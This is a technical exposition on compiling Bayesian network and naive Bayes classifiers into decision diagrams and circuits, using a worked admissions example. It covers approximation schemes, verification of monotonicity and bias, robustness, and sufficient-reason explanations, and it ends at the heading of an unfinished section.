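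In practice the tolerance would be far smaller, but the algorithm only rounds sums up, so the approximate diagram always accepts everything the classifier accepts and possibly more. Its "no" answers are therefore always right, whereas with "W and G" the "yes" answers were. Applying the scheme to the negated classifier and swapping the sinks of the result gives a diagram with reliable "yes" answers. When the two diagrams agree on an instance, their answer is correct.

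The rounding errors multiply from layer to layer, so after n layers the acceptance probability at the root may be too high by a factor of (1 + δ)ⁿ. Chubarian and Turán therefore set δ to roughly ε/n, where ε is the total error they allow, which keeps this factor at about 1 + ε.

A rough calculation shows when approximation saves space. If all instances are again equally likely and m features remain, the smallest non-zero acceptance probability is 1/2ᵐ. If each kept node has an acceptance probability at least 1 + δ times that of the one below it, the layer has at most about 0.69 × m × n/ε nodes. For 60 features and an error of 1%, this limit is about 125,000 nodes in the middle layer, while the exact diagram could need more than a billion. For 30 features, the limit is about 31,000, compared with 32,768 for the exact diagram. For classifiers of the size that Chan and Darwiche tested, approximation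 at this accuracy therefore offers almost no improvement in the worst case.

The algorithm never builds the exact diagram. It treats the weights as integers, so the possible sums are whole numbers in a known range. It finds the acceptance probability of a sum by looking up two values in the finished layer below. Since these probabilities rise with the sum, it can find the next node to keep by binary search. With 2⁶⁰ possible sums, each search takes about 60 steps.

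### Origins in counting knapsack solutions

The scheme comes from the problem of counting how many subsets of n items fit in a knapsack, given the items' weights and the knapsack's capacity. This is the same as counting the positive instances of a linear threshold function. In the admissions constraint 2W′ + F′ + E′ + 2G′ ≤ 2, the items are the missing features, and six subsets fit, one for each positive instance.

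Exact counting is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Morris and Sinclair found the first polynomial-time approximation, a randomized one, and Dyer gave a simpler one in 2003. Two groups then independently found methods that need no randomness. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (Gopalan, Klivans and Meka, 2010) introduced the layer-by-layer rounding described above. It builds a small diagram and counts the instances the diagram accepts. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda, 2010) uses dynamic programming to compute a table of partial results, which approximate the smallest capacity at which a given number of subsets fit.

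Counting has since become faster. Both methods from 2010 take time that grows roughly as n³/ε. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) reduces the exponent of n to 2.4, and a randomized method from 2025 has an exponent of 1.5. Jin and colleagues repeatedly split the items into two groups and combine the approximate counts for each. This estimates the number of solutions but does not produce an ordered diagram, so it does not directly speed up approximate compilation.

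Gopalan and colleagues also extended their method to instances that are not equally likely, provided a small diagram can generate their distribution. Such a diagram has a probability on each edge, and a random walk from the root to the sink produces an instance. Independent features need only one node per layer. If the distribution needs S nodes per layer, the approximate diagram needs at most on the order of n²S/ε nodes per layer.

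Another of their algorithms builds a diagram, from the root down, for a function that it can only query. For each new partial instance, it draws random settings of the remaining features and compares the function's answers with those for a node already in that layer. If the answers almost always agree, it merges the partial instance into that node. With a tolerance of τ, a linear threshold function needs at most 1/τ nodes per layer, and with high probability the finished diagram is wrong on at most 4nτ of all instances. One could apply this algorithm to a naive Bayes classifier without seeing its weights. However, this error bound weights all instances equally, and the errors can go in either direction.

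### Using the classifier's own distribution

The input distribution of a naive Bayes classifier is harder to handle than one with independent features. To generate the next feature with the right probability, a diagram has to track the probability of the positive class given the features so far, which is the running log-odds in another form. A diagram that generates the input distribution exactly may therefore need to distinguish as many log-odds totals as the classifier itself.

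Chubarian and Turán solve this by rounding a second time. For each class, they track the joint probability of that class and the features so far, rounded to a power of a number slightly below 1. Each node stores only the two exponents, and there are polynomially many possible pairs. In the resulting distribution, the probability of every instance is correct to within a factor of about 1 ± ε. They then run the merging algorithm with this distribution and allow each of the two approximations a third of the total error.

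Each node of the approximate diagram therefore records a state of the distribution as well as the sum of the evidence, and the algorithm merges only nodes with the same state.

### Features that depend on one another

In the tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier, which Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt introduced in 1997, each feature may depend on one other feature as well as on the class. Grades might depend on work experience, for example, because students with jobs have less time to study. Good grades then have a different weight for applicants with work experience than for those without, so the log-odds contain a term for the product of W and G. The decision function is a quadratic threshold function, which compares a threshold with a sum that includes products of two variables.

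Such classifiers can compute functions that naive Bayes cannot. Chubarian and colleagues give the example

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ ≥ 2,

which is true when at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 and at least one of x₃ and x₄ is 1. No linear threshold function does this. It would have to accept the instance with only x₁ and x₃ and the one with only x₂ and x₄, but reject the one with only x₁ and x₂ and the one with only x₃ and x₄. Each pair of instances uses every variable once, so the two accepted sums have the same total as the two rejected ones. That is impossible if the accepted sums reach the threshold and the rejected ones do not.

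In a diagram for a tree-augmented classifier, each node must record the sum so far and the value of every earlier feature that affects a later weight. If grades (G) depend on work experience (W), the order W, F, E, G requires nodes to record W until the last layer. With the order W, G, F, E, they can drop W after G. The acceptance probability rises with the sum only among nodes that record the same feature values, so the algorithm merges nodes only within these groups.

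A good feature order keeps the number of groups small. For n features, Chubarian and Turán use an order in which the diagram tracks at most 2 log₃ n values at once. For 81 features, this is at most eight values, which have 256 possible combinations. The number of combinations grows only polynomially with n, so the approximate diagram still has polynomial size.

In *Approximating bounded tree-width Bayesian network classifiers with OBDD* (2020), Chubarian and Turán extended the result to networks in which a feature may depend on several others. The tree-width of a graph measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree has width 1, and densely connected graphs have large widths. The theorem, as Chubarian and colleagues restate it, has four parameters:

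- n, the number of yes-or-no features;
- k, the tree-width of the dependencies among the features;
- q, the number of bits in each conditional probability, none of which may be zero;
- ε, the permitted error.

For every such classifier there is an OBDD with error at most ε under the input distribution. Its size and construction time are polynomial in nᵏ, q and 1/ε. The term nᵏ comes from the remembered values, whose number grows in proportion to k log n. The bound is polynomial for a fixed k, but its exponent increases with k, so it is of little use for densely connected networks.

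The theorem does not require the input distribution. The 2020 extension permits any distribution that a mixture of small generating diagrams can approximate. A university that expects a different applicant pool could therefore use its own estimate, provided such a mixture can approximate it.

### Additive and multiplicative error

An approximate diagram has an additive error of at most ε if the probability of a wrong answer is at most ε. It has a multiplicative error of at most ε if that probability is at most ε times the probability of a yes. "W and G" has an additive error of 0.96%. The classifier admits 29.7% of applicants, so the multiplicative error is 0.96/29.7, or 3.2%.

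The difference between additive and multiplicative error is large when positive decisions are rare. If a screening classifier flags one patient in 10,000, a diagram that always outputs "no" has an additive error of only 0.01%, although it misses every flagged patient. A multiplicative error of 1% allows at most one wrong answer per million patients. Multiplicative error gives no similar protection for rare negative decisions. If a classifier outputs "yes" in 99.9% of cases, the constant "yes" has a multiplicative error of about 0.1%. If the rare rejections matter, it is better to compile the negated classifier.

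Chubarian and Turán's theorem for tree-augmented classifiers mentions only an "error at most ε", but their proof gives a stronger, one-sided multiplicative bound. The diagram accepts every input the classifier accepts, and its probability of accepting is at most 1 + ε times the classifier's. The 2025 restatement for bounded tree-width uses the word "multiplicative". The two versions are compatible, since a multiplicative error of ε is also an additive error of at most ε.

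For quadratic threshold functions in general, a polynomial-time algorithm can at best give an additive guarantee, unless P = NP. Deciding whether such a function has any positive instance is NP-complete, and a multiplicative approximation would decide it, because it must return zero exactly when the true probability is zero. The theorem avoids this obstacle by limiting the tree-width.

Chubarian and Turán's paper on tree-augmented classifiers contains no experiments. The only experiment in the 2025 paper tests whether a program for learning additive models recovers the interactions in a known network. Neither paper describes an implementation of the approximation scheme, so it remains unclear how large its diagrams would be for real classifiers and how far the actual error would fall below the guarantee.

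### Exact compilers for richer networks

Work on exact compilation has progressed further in practice. Shih and colleagues extended the 2003 algorithm to latent-tree classifiers, which are tree-shaped networks with the class at the root, the features at the leaves and hidden variables in between. For instance, the exam and grades might both depend on a hidden variable for academic ability, which depends on the class.

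Once the compiler has read all the features in one branch of the tree, it can remove the branch and adjust the prior of the class. This leaves a smaller latent-tree classifier, so the compiler can merge nodes as before. It cannot summarize a branch this way while it is still reading the branch's features, so the algorithm reads the branch with the fewest features first. For n features with at most b values each, the size of the diagram grows at most as b^(3n/4), compared with b^(n/2) for naive Bayes. With 40 yes-or-no features, these values are about a billion and about a million. If the root has several branches with similar numbers of features, the b^(n/2) bound applies again.

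A year later, *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) presented a compiler for networks of any structure. It reads the features in blocks. Between consecutive blocks, a single hidden variable must separate the unread features from the class and the features already read. In the example with academic ability, W and F form the first block and E and G the second. After the first block, the exam and grades affect the decision only through what they reveal about academic ability. The compiler can then check whether different settings of W and F leave equivalent sub-classifiers. If few variables in a network separate its features in this way, the blocks are large and there are few opportunities to merge.

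Zhang and Darwiche replaced the search for equivalent sub-classifiers with a test of whether the remaining features matter. Their algorithm arranges the features in a tree instead of a sequence. It derives this tree from a jointree, a standard structure for computing probabilities in Bayesian networks. Each edge of a jointree has a set of variables S that separates the two sides of the network.

Suppose the algorithm has read the features u on the side of the class, and the features v on the other side are still open. To compare class i with class j, it computes for each setting s of the separating variables the difference

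Δ(s) = Pr(class i, u, s) − Pr(class j, u, s).

The final comparison depends on the sum of Δ(s) × Pr(v | s) over all s. If Δ(s) is zero or negative for every s, this sum cannot be positive, so no values of v can lead to class i. If Δ(s) is positive for every s and every competing class j, the decision will be class i whatever v is. In both cases the algorithm can stop without processing v, but it has to continue when the signs are mixed.

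In the admissions example, after reading W and F, the algorithm would compare the probabilities of admission and rejection twice, once assuming high academic ability and once assuming low. If admission is more probable in both cases, the exam and grades cannot change the decision, because they affect only how likely the applicant is to have high ability.

The test compares classes in pairs, so it handles any number of them without the equivalence regions that Chan and Darwiche envisaged. However, it applies only where the separating variables include neither the class nor any feature. In a naive Bayes classifier, the class connects all the features, so it belongs to every separating set. The 2026 algorithm could then never stop early and would go through all the instances, so the 2003 algorithm is the better choice for these classifiers.

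### The 2026 benchmark

Zhang and Darwiche compared their program with the 2019 program on 554 problems. Each problem consists of a Bayesian network, a set of features, a target variable as the class, and a threshold. They used five networks of 54 to 223 variables and chose between 13 and 30 features in each. Each combination of network, features and target appears twice, once with a threshold of .50 and once with the average probability of the class over all instances. All the targets have two values because the older program cannot handle more.

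With a limit of four hours per problem, the new program completed 492 problems and the old one 166. The new program still could not complete 62 problems. It is written in Python and the old one in Java, so the choice of language probably did not help the new program.

Zhang and Darwiche also report results on four harder problems from the 2019 paper. These come from andes, the largest of the networks, and have 22 yes-or-no features and a threshold of .50. On three of them, the older program took longer than the main benchmark's four-hour limit.

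| Target | Time, 2019 program | Time, 2026 program | Nodes, 2019 program | Nodes, 2026 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 3 h 15 min | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 6 h 46 min | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 7 h 24 min | 32 min | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 7 h 38 min | 4 min 22 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

The new program is about 14 to 980 times as fast on these problems. The sizes differ much less, so the program mainly reduces the time it takes to find a compact form. For CNBG, a circuit of 2,453 nodes represents a class with 1,719,892 of the 4,194,304 possible instances.

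The running time of compilation grows exponentially with what Zhang and Darwiche call the compilation width. For the andes network with all 22 features, this width averages 27.7, compared with 40 for computing the decision on every instance separately. Whether compiling a network with more features is feasible depends on how well its hidden variables separate those features.

### Why circuits replaced diagrams

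The 2019 program produces OBDDs, while the 2026 program produces a logical circuit for each class. In these circuits, the inputs of an "or" gate never share a variable, a property Zhang and Darwiche call OR-decomposability. They want this property because it lets them quickly compute the reasons for individual decisions.

An OBDD normally translates into a circuit with the opposite property. A node that tests x and leads to A if x is 1 and to B if x is 0 becomes

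(x and A) or (not x and B).

The inputs of each "and" share no variables, because x does not occur again in A or B. The inputs of the "or" do share variables, since both mention x. But one can also write the same node as

(not x or A) and (x or B).

Now the inputs of each "or" share no variables. This conversion works for every node, so an OBDD can become an OR-decomposable circuit without growing. The need for OR-decomposability therefore did not justify giving up OBDDs.

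The new algorithm builds circuits because it follows a tree of features. It goes through the possible settings of the features on one side of the tree and, for each setting, builds a circuit for the other side. A circuit can join these parts directly, while an OBDD would have to put them in a single order. The algorithm first builds a circuit for all the instances outside the class, in which the inputs of each "and" share no variables. It then negates this circuit, turning each "and" into an "or" and vice versa, which gives an OR-decomposable circuit for the class.

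The drawback is that OR-decomposable circuits are no longer canonical, so two different circuits may represent the same function. OR-decomposability alone also does not provide the efficient equivalence test that Chan and Darwiche needed to compare classifiers.

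## Questions about the whole classifier

Many of Chan and Darwiche's questions about a classifier require comparing it with another one. Others require counting, or fixing a few features and comparing the resulting functions. In the table, f and g are decision functions with reduced diagrams in the same feature order, s is the size of a diagram, and f[X=0] is f with feature X set to absent.

| Question | Logical form | Operation | Time |
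|---|---|---|---|
| Do two classifiers agree everywhere? | f ≡ g | compare the diagrams | s |
| Where do they disagree? | f ⊕ g | combine with "exclusive or" | s₁ × s₂ |
| How many instances are positive? | number of x with f(x) = 1 | counting pass | s |
| How often is the answer yes within a class? | Pr(f = 1 given the class) | probability pass | s |
| Does every positive instance have X or Y? | f[X=0, Y=0] ≡ no | fix two features | s |
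| Is the classifier monotone? | f[X=0] implies f[X=1], for every X | test implications | s² |
| Are X and Y interchangeable? | f[X=1, Y=0] ≡ f[X=0, Y=1] | fix two features twice, compare | s |
| Can X alone change a decision? | f[X=0] ≢ f[X=1] | look for a node that tests X | s |
| How many features must change to flip the decision on x? | distance from x to the nearest instance with the other answer | find the cheapest path | s |

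*Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) uses compiled diagrams to check the behaviour of classifiers, with case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment. Further case studies, on classifiers from the literature, accompanied the 2019 compiler for Bayesian networks of any structure. The answers below for the admissions classifier are calculated from the rates in Shih and colleagues' example.

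### Where two classifiers disagree

Raising the prior from .30 to .50 changes no decision, as the equivalence interval at the root showed. Raising it to .52 changes one. The exclusive-or of the old and new diagrams has a single positive instance, a first-time applicant with good grades and nothing else in their favor, who is now admitted.

Comparing diagrams is more useful when many parameters change at once. Chan and Darwiche suggest rounding as one application. If we round the prior log-odds and all eight weights of the admissions classifier to the nearest whole number, the diagram stays the same, although applicants with W, F and E and those with F, E and G now lie exactly on the threshold. Cutting off the decimals instead changes two decisions. Both exam weights become zero, and the classifier admits anyone with at least two of W, F and G.

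Chan and Darwiche also use equivalence to check whether another feature is worth adding. If the classifier with the extra feature agrees with the old one on every instance, the feature can never affect a decision. Suppose the university considers asking for a reference letter and expects a good letter from 50% of the positive class and 40% of the negative class. A good letter would add 0.223 to the log-odds, and the lack of one would subtract 0.182. Every admitted applicant is at least 0.258 above the threshold and every rejected one at least 0.880 below it, so the letter would not change any decision. If 60% of the positive class had good letters, the lack of one would subtract 0.405. The applicant with everything except good grades would then need a good letter to be admitted.

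Chan and Darwiche also mention comparing classifiers that different learning algorithms produce from the same data, and comparing the classifiers that one algorithm produces before and after it receives more data.

The number of instances on which two classifiers disagree can be a poor measure of how often they disagree in practice. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Choi and Van den Broeck, 2018) instead uses expected classification agreement, which weights each instance by its probability. To remove features that are costly to observe, its algorithm searches for the subset of features and the new threshold that maximize expected agreement within a given budget.

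For the admissions classifier, dropping both F and E leaves the two-node approximation "W and G", whose expected agreement with the original is 99.04%. Keeping only one of F and E would not raise this figure, because the decision depends on whether an applicant has both.

### Counts and rates

The counting pass and a probability pass for each class give the following values at the nodes of the reduced diagram, numbered as in the compilation:

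| Node | Tests | Positive instances from here on | Probability of a yes, positive class | Probability of a yes, negative class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | G | 1 | .970 | .110 |
| 6 | E | 1 | .388 | .017 |
| 4 | E | 3 | .982 | .244 |
| 3 | F | 1 | .272 | .003 |
| 2 | F | 5 | .978 | .137 |
| 1 | W | 6 | .950 | .017 |

Six of the 16 instances are positive: five of the eight with work experience (node 2) and one of the eight without it (node 3). The classifier admits 95.0% of the positive class and 1.7% of the negative class. Given these rates and the prior, 96.1% of the applicants it admits belong to the positive class.

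These rates are calculated from the model's probabilities. If the features are not independent within each class, the real rates will differ, and only data on real applicants can show by how much.

We can also check general statements about admitted applicants by fixing features. Fixing W and G as absent leaves only the "no" sink, so everyone who gets in has work experience or good grades. Fixing F and E as absent leaves "W and G", which has a path to "yes". So not everyone who gets in has F or E, and an applicant with only work experience and good grades is a counterexample.

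### Monotone classifiers and interchangeable features

A classifier is monotone if adding a feature to a positive instance never makes it negative. A university would presumably want its admissions classifier to be monotone, since nobody should be rejected for passing an exam. According to Shih and colleagues, testing whether a Bayesian network classifier is monotone is generally difficult, but the test takes only quadratic time on an OBDD.

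For F, the test compares two functions. With F absent, the classifier admits applicants with both W and G. With F present, it admits those with at least two of W, E and G. Everyone who meets the first condition also meets the second, so being a first-time applicant never turns an admission into a rejection. The same holds for the other three features, so the classifier is monotone.

Here the weights alone would have been enough to show that the classifier is monotone, because every feature has a higher weight when present than when absent. But a classifier can still be monotone if a feature has a lower weight when present. Suppose good reference letters were more common in the negative class (50%) than in the positive class (40%). A good letter would then lower the log-odds by 0.223, and the lack of one would raise them by 0.182. Neither change is large enough to affect any decision, so the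 classifier with five features would still be monotone.

Two features are interchangeable if swapping their values never changes the decision. Only instances that have exactly one of the two features need checking. With F present and E absent, the admissions classifier reduces to "W and G". With E present and F absent, it also reduces to "W and G", so F and E are interchangeable despite their different weights. W and G are also interchangeable, because having either one without the other leaves "F and E". W and F are not interchangeable, because having W without F leaves "G", while having F without W leaves "E and G". For example, the classifier admits an applicant with only W and G but rejects one with only F and G.

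Interchangeable features make a classifier easier to describe. The decision now depends only on how many of W and G an applicant has and how many of F and E, so there are nine cases instead of 16.

### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

A protected feature is one that a decision should not depend on, such as gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. The bias can help or hurt an applicant.

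Suppose first-time status (F) is protected in the admissions example. The "exclusive or" of the functions for F present and F absent is true when an applicant has E and exactly one of W and G. Changing F therefore changes the decision for two of the eight settings of the other features. Each setting covers two instances, one with F and one without, so four of the 16 decisions are biased. About 2.8% of applicants receive a biased decision.

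The same calculation for every feature shows how loosely the coefficients in the weighted sum correspond to influence on decisions:

| Feature | Coefficient | Settings of the other features in which it changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| G | 5.567 | 4 of 8 |
| W | 5.375 | 4 of 8 |
| F | 2.234 | 2 of 8 |
| E | 1.329 | 2 of 8 |

When there are several protected features, changing them one at a time can miss a biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. Bob has good grades and failed the exam, but he is male and comes from a rich hometown. Changing only one of these two features does not change the decision, because the other is enough to get him admitted. Bob is rejected if both are changed, so the decision is biased.

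A classifier is biased if it makes different decisions on two instances that differ only in protected features. To detect bias, it is enough to check one protected feature at a time, because if we turn one such instance into the other by changing these features one by one, the decision must switch at some step. A reduced OBDD tests exactly the features its function depends on, so the classifier is biased if and only if some node tests a protected feature.

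Listing all the biased decisions is harder because it involves forgetting the protected features, and forgetting many variables can make an OBDD much larger. One solution is to put the protected features last in the variable order when compiling the classifier. Any path that reaches a node testing a protected feature can then still end in either answer, depending only on the protected features, so the biased decisions are exactly those whose paths reach such a node.

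An unbiased decision can also show that a classifier is biased. The applicant with all four features gets in whether or not F is present, because W and G are enough. But W, F and E are also enough, and none of these three can be left out, so without G the applicant's admission would depend on F. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased exactly when, for some decision, a minimal set of features sufficient for that decision includes a protected feature.

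This definition covers only the direct use of a protected feature. If the university raises its probability threshold to .70, the classifier admits exactly the applicants with both W and G. It no longer uses F, so it is unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. Under the model's probabilities, however, it admits 56.3% of first-time applicants and 13.8% of the others, compared with 59.1% and 13.8% at the original threshold. Most of the gap comes from work experience and good grades, which are more common among first-time applicants. Someone who objects to unequal admission rates would need to compute each group's rate by fixing F and calculating probabilities in a pass over the diagram.

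### How many features must change

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of features that must change to flip it. It equals the length of the shortest path from the root of the diagram to the opposite sink, where an edge has length 1 if it contradicts the instance and 0 if it agrees with it. For the applicant with all four features, one shortest path to "no" goes through "W absent" and "F absent", so the robustness is 2.

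In the admissions classifier, changing a single feature can flip 12 of the 16 decisions. The other four need two changes, and they are the decisions for applicants with all the features, with none, with only F and with only E. The average over all instances is 1.25 changes. Under the input distribution, 62% of applicants need two changes, mainly because 38% of all applicants have none of the features.

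Finding the robustness of one decision takes time linear in the size of the diagram. Finding all the instances with a robustness of 1 requires combining the results for every feature with "or", and the diagram can grow with each combination. Shi and colleagues showed in 2020 how to compute the expected robustness of a neural network from its compiled form. They found that two networks trained on the same handwritten digits could both be very accurate on test images yet differ greatly in robustness.

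In *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, Darwiche and Marquis (2021) call a positive instance a boundary model if changing a single feature can make it negative. In the admissions example, five of the six positive instances are boundary models, and the exception is the applicant with every feature. They prove that the boundary models of a formula characterize all its positive instances, although there can be exponentially fewer of them. For example, a classifier that accepts any instance with at least one of 30 features has more than a billion positive instances but only 30 boundary models, which are the instances with exactly one feature.

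### The same questions without the diagram

Without a diagram, one has to work from the coefficients and the threshold of 8.680. F changes the decision exactly when the coefficients of the other features present add up to at least 6.446 but less than 8.680. The only combinations in that range are "W and E" (6.704) and "E and G" (6.896). F and E would not be interchangeable if some combination of W and G added up to at least 6.446 but less than 7.351, because adding F would then be enough for a yes and adding E would not. The possible totals are 0, 5.375, 5.567 and 10.942, all outside that range, so F and E are interchangeable.

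With many features, finding a combination in a given range is as hard as the subset sum problem. If all coefficients are positive integers and feature X has a coefficient of 1, X can change a decision exactly when some of the other coefficients add up to the threshold minus 1. A fast method for deciding whether a feature ever matters would therefore also solve subset sum.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, give a systematic account of such questions. They compare linear models (which they call perceptrons) with free binary decision diagrams, the FBDDs of the knowledge compilation map, and with neural networks. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if fixing their values guarantees it. It is globally sufficient if this is true for every instance, so that the other features never matter. The table gives the complexity of five questions, each asked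 about one decision and about all decisions:

| Question | Linear model, one decision | Linear model, all decisions | FBDD, all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given set of features sufficient? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| What share of settings keeps the decision if a given set stays fixed? | #P-complete | #P-complete | polynomial |
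| Is a given feature redundant, meaning in no minimal sufficient set? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Is a given feature necessary, meaning that changing it alone changes the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

If P differs from NP, linear models are therefore strictly harder to interpret globally than locally for the two questions about sufficient sets, but not for the other three. Every OBDD is an FBDD, so all five global questions take polynomial time once the diagram has been built.

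The hardness results for linear models describe the worst case. Bassan and colleagues find that questions about global sufficiency and global redundancy are in the same complexity class for neural networks as for linear models. Hidden layers make these questions harder only when they concern a single decision.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the minimal globally sufficient set is unique, which makes the global questions about sufficiency easy on diagrams. The set consists of the features that can change some decision, which in a reduced OBDD are the features its nodes test. For the admissions classifier it contains all four features. With a threshold of .70 it shrinks to W and G, although the weights of F and E have not changed. By contrast, a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. Deciding whether one decision has a sufficient set of at most k features is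 NP-complete on FBDDs but takes polynomial time on a linear model, so the weights are worth keeping after compiling.

The link to subset sum also settles several questions not in the table. Deciding whether two linear models agree everywhere is coNP-complete, because comparing two neighbouring thresholds solves subset sum, as in the argument of Abío and colleagues. Deciding whether two features with different coefficients are interchangeable is coNP-complete for a similar reason. The classifier is monotone if no coefficient is negative. If some are negative, it is monotone exactly when all the features with negative coefficients are redundant, which is also coNP-complete to decide. Computing how often the classifier outputs yes within a class is at least as hard as counting the inputs for which it outputs yes, since the features may each be present in that class with probability 1/2.

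Questions that depend only on the best or worst case are easy to answer from the weights. To find the robustness of a decision, one changes features until the decision flips, starting with those that move the total furthest towards the other side of the threshold. To check whether good grades are indispensable for admission, one gives an applicant everything except good grades and computes the total. It is 0.258, which is enough at a probability threshold of .50 but not at .57, where the total would have to reach 0.282.

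*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies global necessary reasons for a class, which are conditions that every instance in the class satisfies. Each reason is a conjunction of requirements that a feature has a certain value or that two features have equal or different values. One reason is more informative than another if fewer instances satisfy it, and a reason is minimal if no other reason is more informative.

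A global necessary reason differs from a necessary feature as Bassan and colleagues define it, which must change the decision whenever it changes. In a linear model, a feature can do that for every instance only if the decision always matches the feature or its opposite. At a threshold of .57, good grades are a global necessary reason for admission, but they are not a necessary feature for every instance, because an applicant with none of the features would still be rejected after gaining good grades.

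Calautti and colleagues prove that checking whether a condition is a global necessary reason takes logarithmic memory for linear models and is NL-complete for binary decision diagrams. Both results imply polynomial time, and both still hold when the reason must be minimal. For neural networks, the check is coNP-complete, and requiring minimality raises it to the class Dᴾ, which combines an NP problem with a coNP problem. One can therefore find a minimal reason for a linear model or a diagram quickly, by starting with the empty condition and adding parts as long as every instance in the class still satisfies it.

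For the admissions classifier with a threshold of .50, this procedure stops at the empty condition, because no feature is common to all six positive instances and no two features always match or always differ across them. Everyone admitted has work experience or good grades, but the language can't express this because it has no general "or". Calautti and colleagues left it out deliberately, because a condition using it could describe the classifier completely but might become exponentially long.

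## Reasons for single decisions

A rejected applicant will want to know why the classifier rejected this application, but may not care how it treats everyone else. Shih and colleagues compiled classifiers into diagrams mainly to answer such questions, and their 2018 paper proposes two kinds of explanation. Both identify a small part of the instance that accounts for the decision, but under different assumptions about the rest of the instance.

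### Two kinds of explanation

A minimum-cardinality explanation of a yes is what remains of an instance after removing as many features as possible while the answer stays yes. For a no, one adds as many missing features as possible while the answer stays no.

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any value from this minimal set would lose the guarantee. Shih and colleagues called it a PI-explanation, because logicians call such a set a prime implicant. Other authors call it an abductive explanation.

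The following table gives both kinds of explanation for some of the 16 applicants:

| Features present | Decision | Minimum-cardinality explanations | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, F, E, G | yes | only W and G present | WG; WFE; FEG |
| W, E, G | yes | only W and G present | WG |
| W, F | no | only E and G absent | no E and no G |
| G | no | only W and F absent; only W and E absent | no W and no F; no W and no E |

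The applicant with all four features has one minimum-cardinality explanation, work experience and good grades (WG). The classifier would still give a positive decision for someone with only those two features. WG is also a sufficient reason, as are WFE and FEG. The last two are larger than WG but still minimal, because no feature can be left out of either.

Besides differing in size, the two kinds of explanation guarantee different things. A minimum-cardinality explanation of a positive decision guarantees that decision only for the instance in which all the other features are absent, whereas a sufficient reason guarantees it for every setting of the other features. Suppose a classifier's decision is positive exactly when X is present and Y is absent, which is possible for a naive Bayes classifier if Y counts as evidence against. For an instance with only X present, the minimum-cardinality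 explanation is the instance itself, so X seems solely responsible. However, the only sufficient reason is "X present and Y absent", because adding Y would change the decision.

This difference disappears for monotone classifiers. If the decision is yes with all the other features absent, it is also yes when some of them are present, because adding a feature never turns a yes into a no. Shih and colleagues prove that the minimum-cardinality explanations of a monotone classifier match its shortest sufficient reasons one to one. The admissions classifier is monotone, so its minimum-cardinality explanations all appear among the sufficient reasons in the table.

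Any naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no features becomes monotone if we relabel each feature's values so that "present" always means the value with the higher weight. In the example with X and Y, we would replace Y with "Y is missing". The minimum-cardinality explanation then has two features present and matches the sufficient reason. For these classifiers, whether the two kinds of explanation agree depends only on how the values are labeled.

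### Computing both kinds on the diagram

For a yes, the algorithm for minimum-cardinality explanations first fixes the features that the instance lacks as absent. It then computes, from the sinks up to the root, the smallest number of features that must be present to reach "yes":

m(v) = the smaller of m(v₀) and 1 + m(v₁),

where v₀ and v₁ are the nodes that v leads to if its feature is absent or present. The "yes" sink has the value 0 and the "no" sink infinity. A second pass redirects every edge that is not on a cheapest path to "no", and sets skipped features to absent. For a no, the algorithm first negates the diagram and then counts absent features instead.

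For the applicant with all four features, no feature needs to be fixed. In the reduced diagram with the order W, F, E, G, node 9 gets the value 1, node 4 gets 1, node 6 gets 2, node 2 gets 1 and node 3 gets 3. The root gets 2, because the branch for W present gives 1 + 1 and the branch for W absent gives 3. The only path with this minimum value has W present, F absent and G present.

Each step handles every edge at most once, so the time is linear in the size of the diagram. The result is an OBDD that accepts exactly the minimum-cardinality explanations, and another pass can count them.

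Sufficient reasons need a recursion. Let X be the feature tested at the root, and let f₀ and f₁ be the functions that remain when X is absent and when it is present. There are two cases for a yes:

- If a sufficient reason does not mention X, it must guarantee a yes for both values of X. It is then a sufficient reason for "f₀ and f₁".
- If it mentions X, the rest of it is a sufficient reason for whichever of f₀ and f₁ belongs to the instance's value of X. This rest must not already be a reason of the first kind, or X would be superfluous.

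The root of the diagram tests for work experience (W). Without W, the decision is yes exactly when the applicant has F, E and G; with W, it is yes exactly when the applicant has G or both F and E. An applicant with all four features therefore has three sufficient reasons for a yes. The conjunction of the two functions is FEG, which is the only reason that does not include W. The function for W present has the sufficient reasons G and FE, and adding W to each gives WG and WFE.

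The recursion forms a conjunction at every level, and each conjunction can multiply the size of the diagrams, so linear time is not guaranteed. Darwiche and Hirth knew of no bound on the running time. They also argued that the algorithm can miss reasons because it derives from methods for computing a cover, a set of prime implicants that fully describes the function but may not include all of them. Their example is the function "X and Z, or Y without Z". An instance with all three features has the sufficient reasons XZ and XY, and a cover may omit XY. The recursion described above finds both because it considers both cases for every feature, so this criticism seems to apply more to covers in general than to the published procedure.

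On a classifier with 16 features, the search took 0.02 seconds per instance on average, and the diagram of the reasons had 139 nodes. Computing a cover for the whole function and then selecting the reasons for the instance took twice as long and needed 2,144 nodes.

### A congressional voting record

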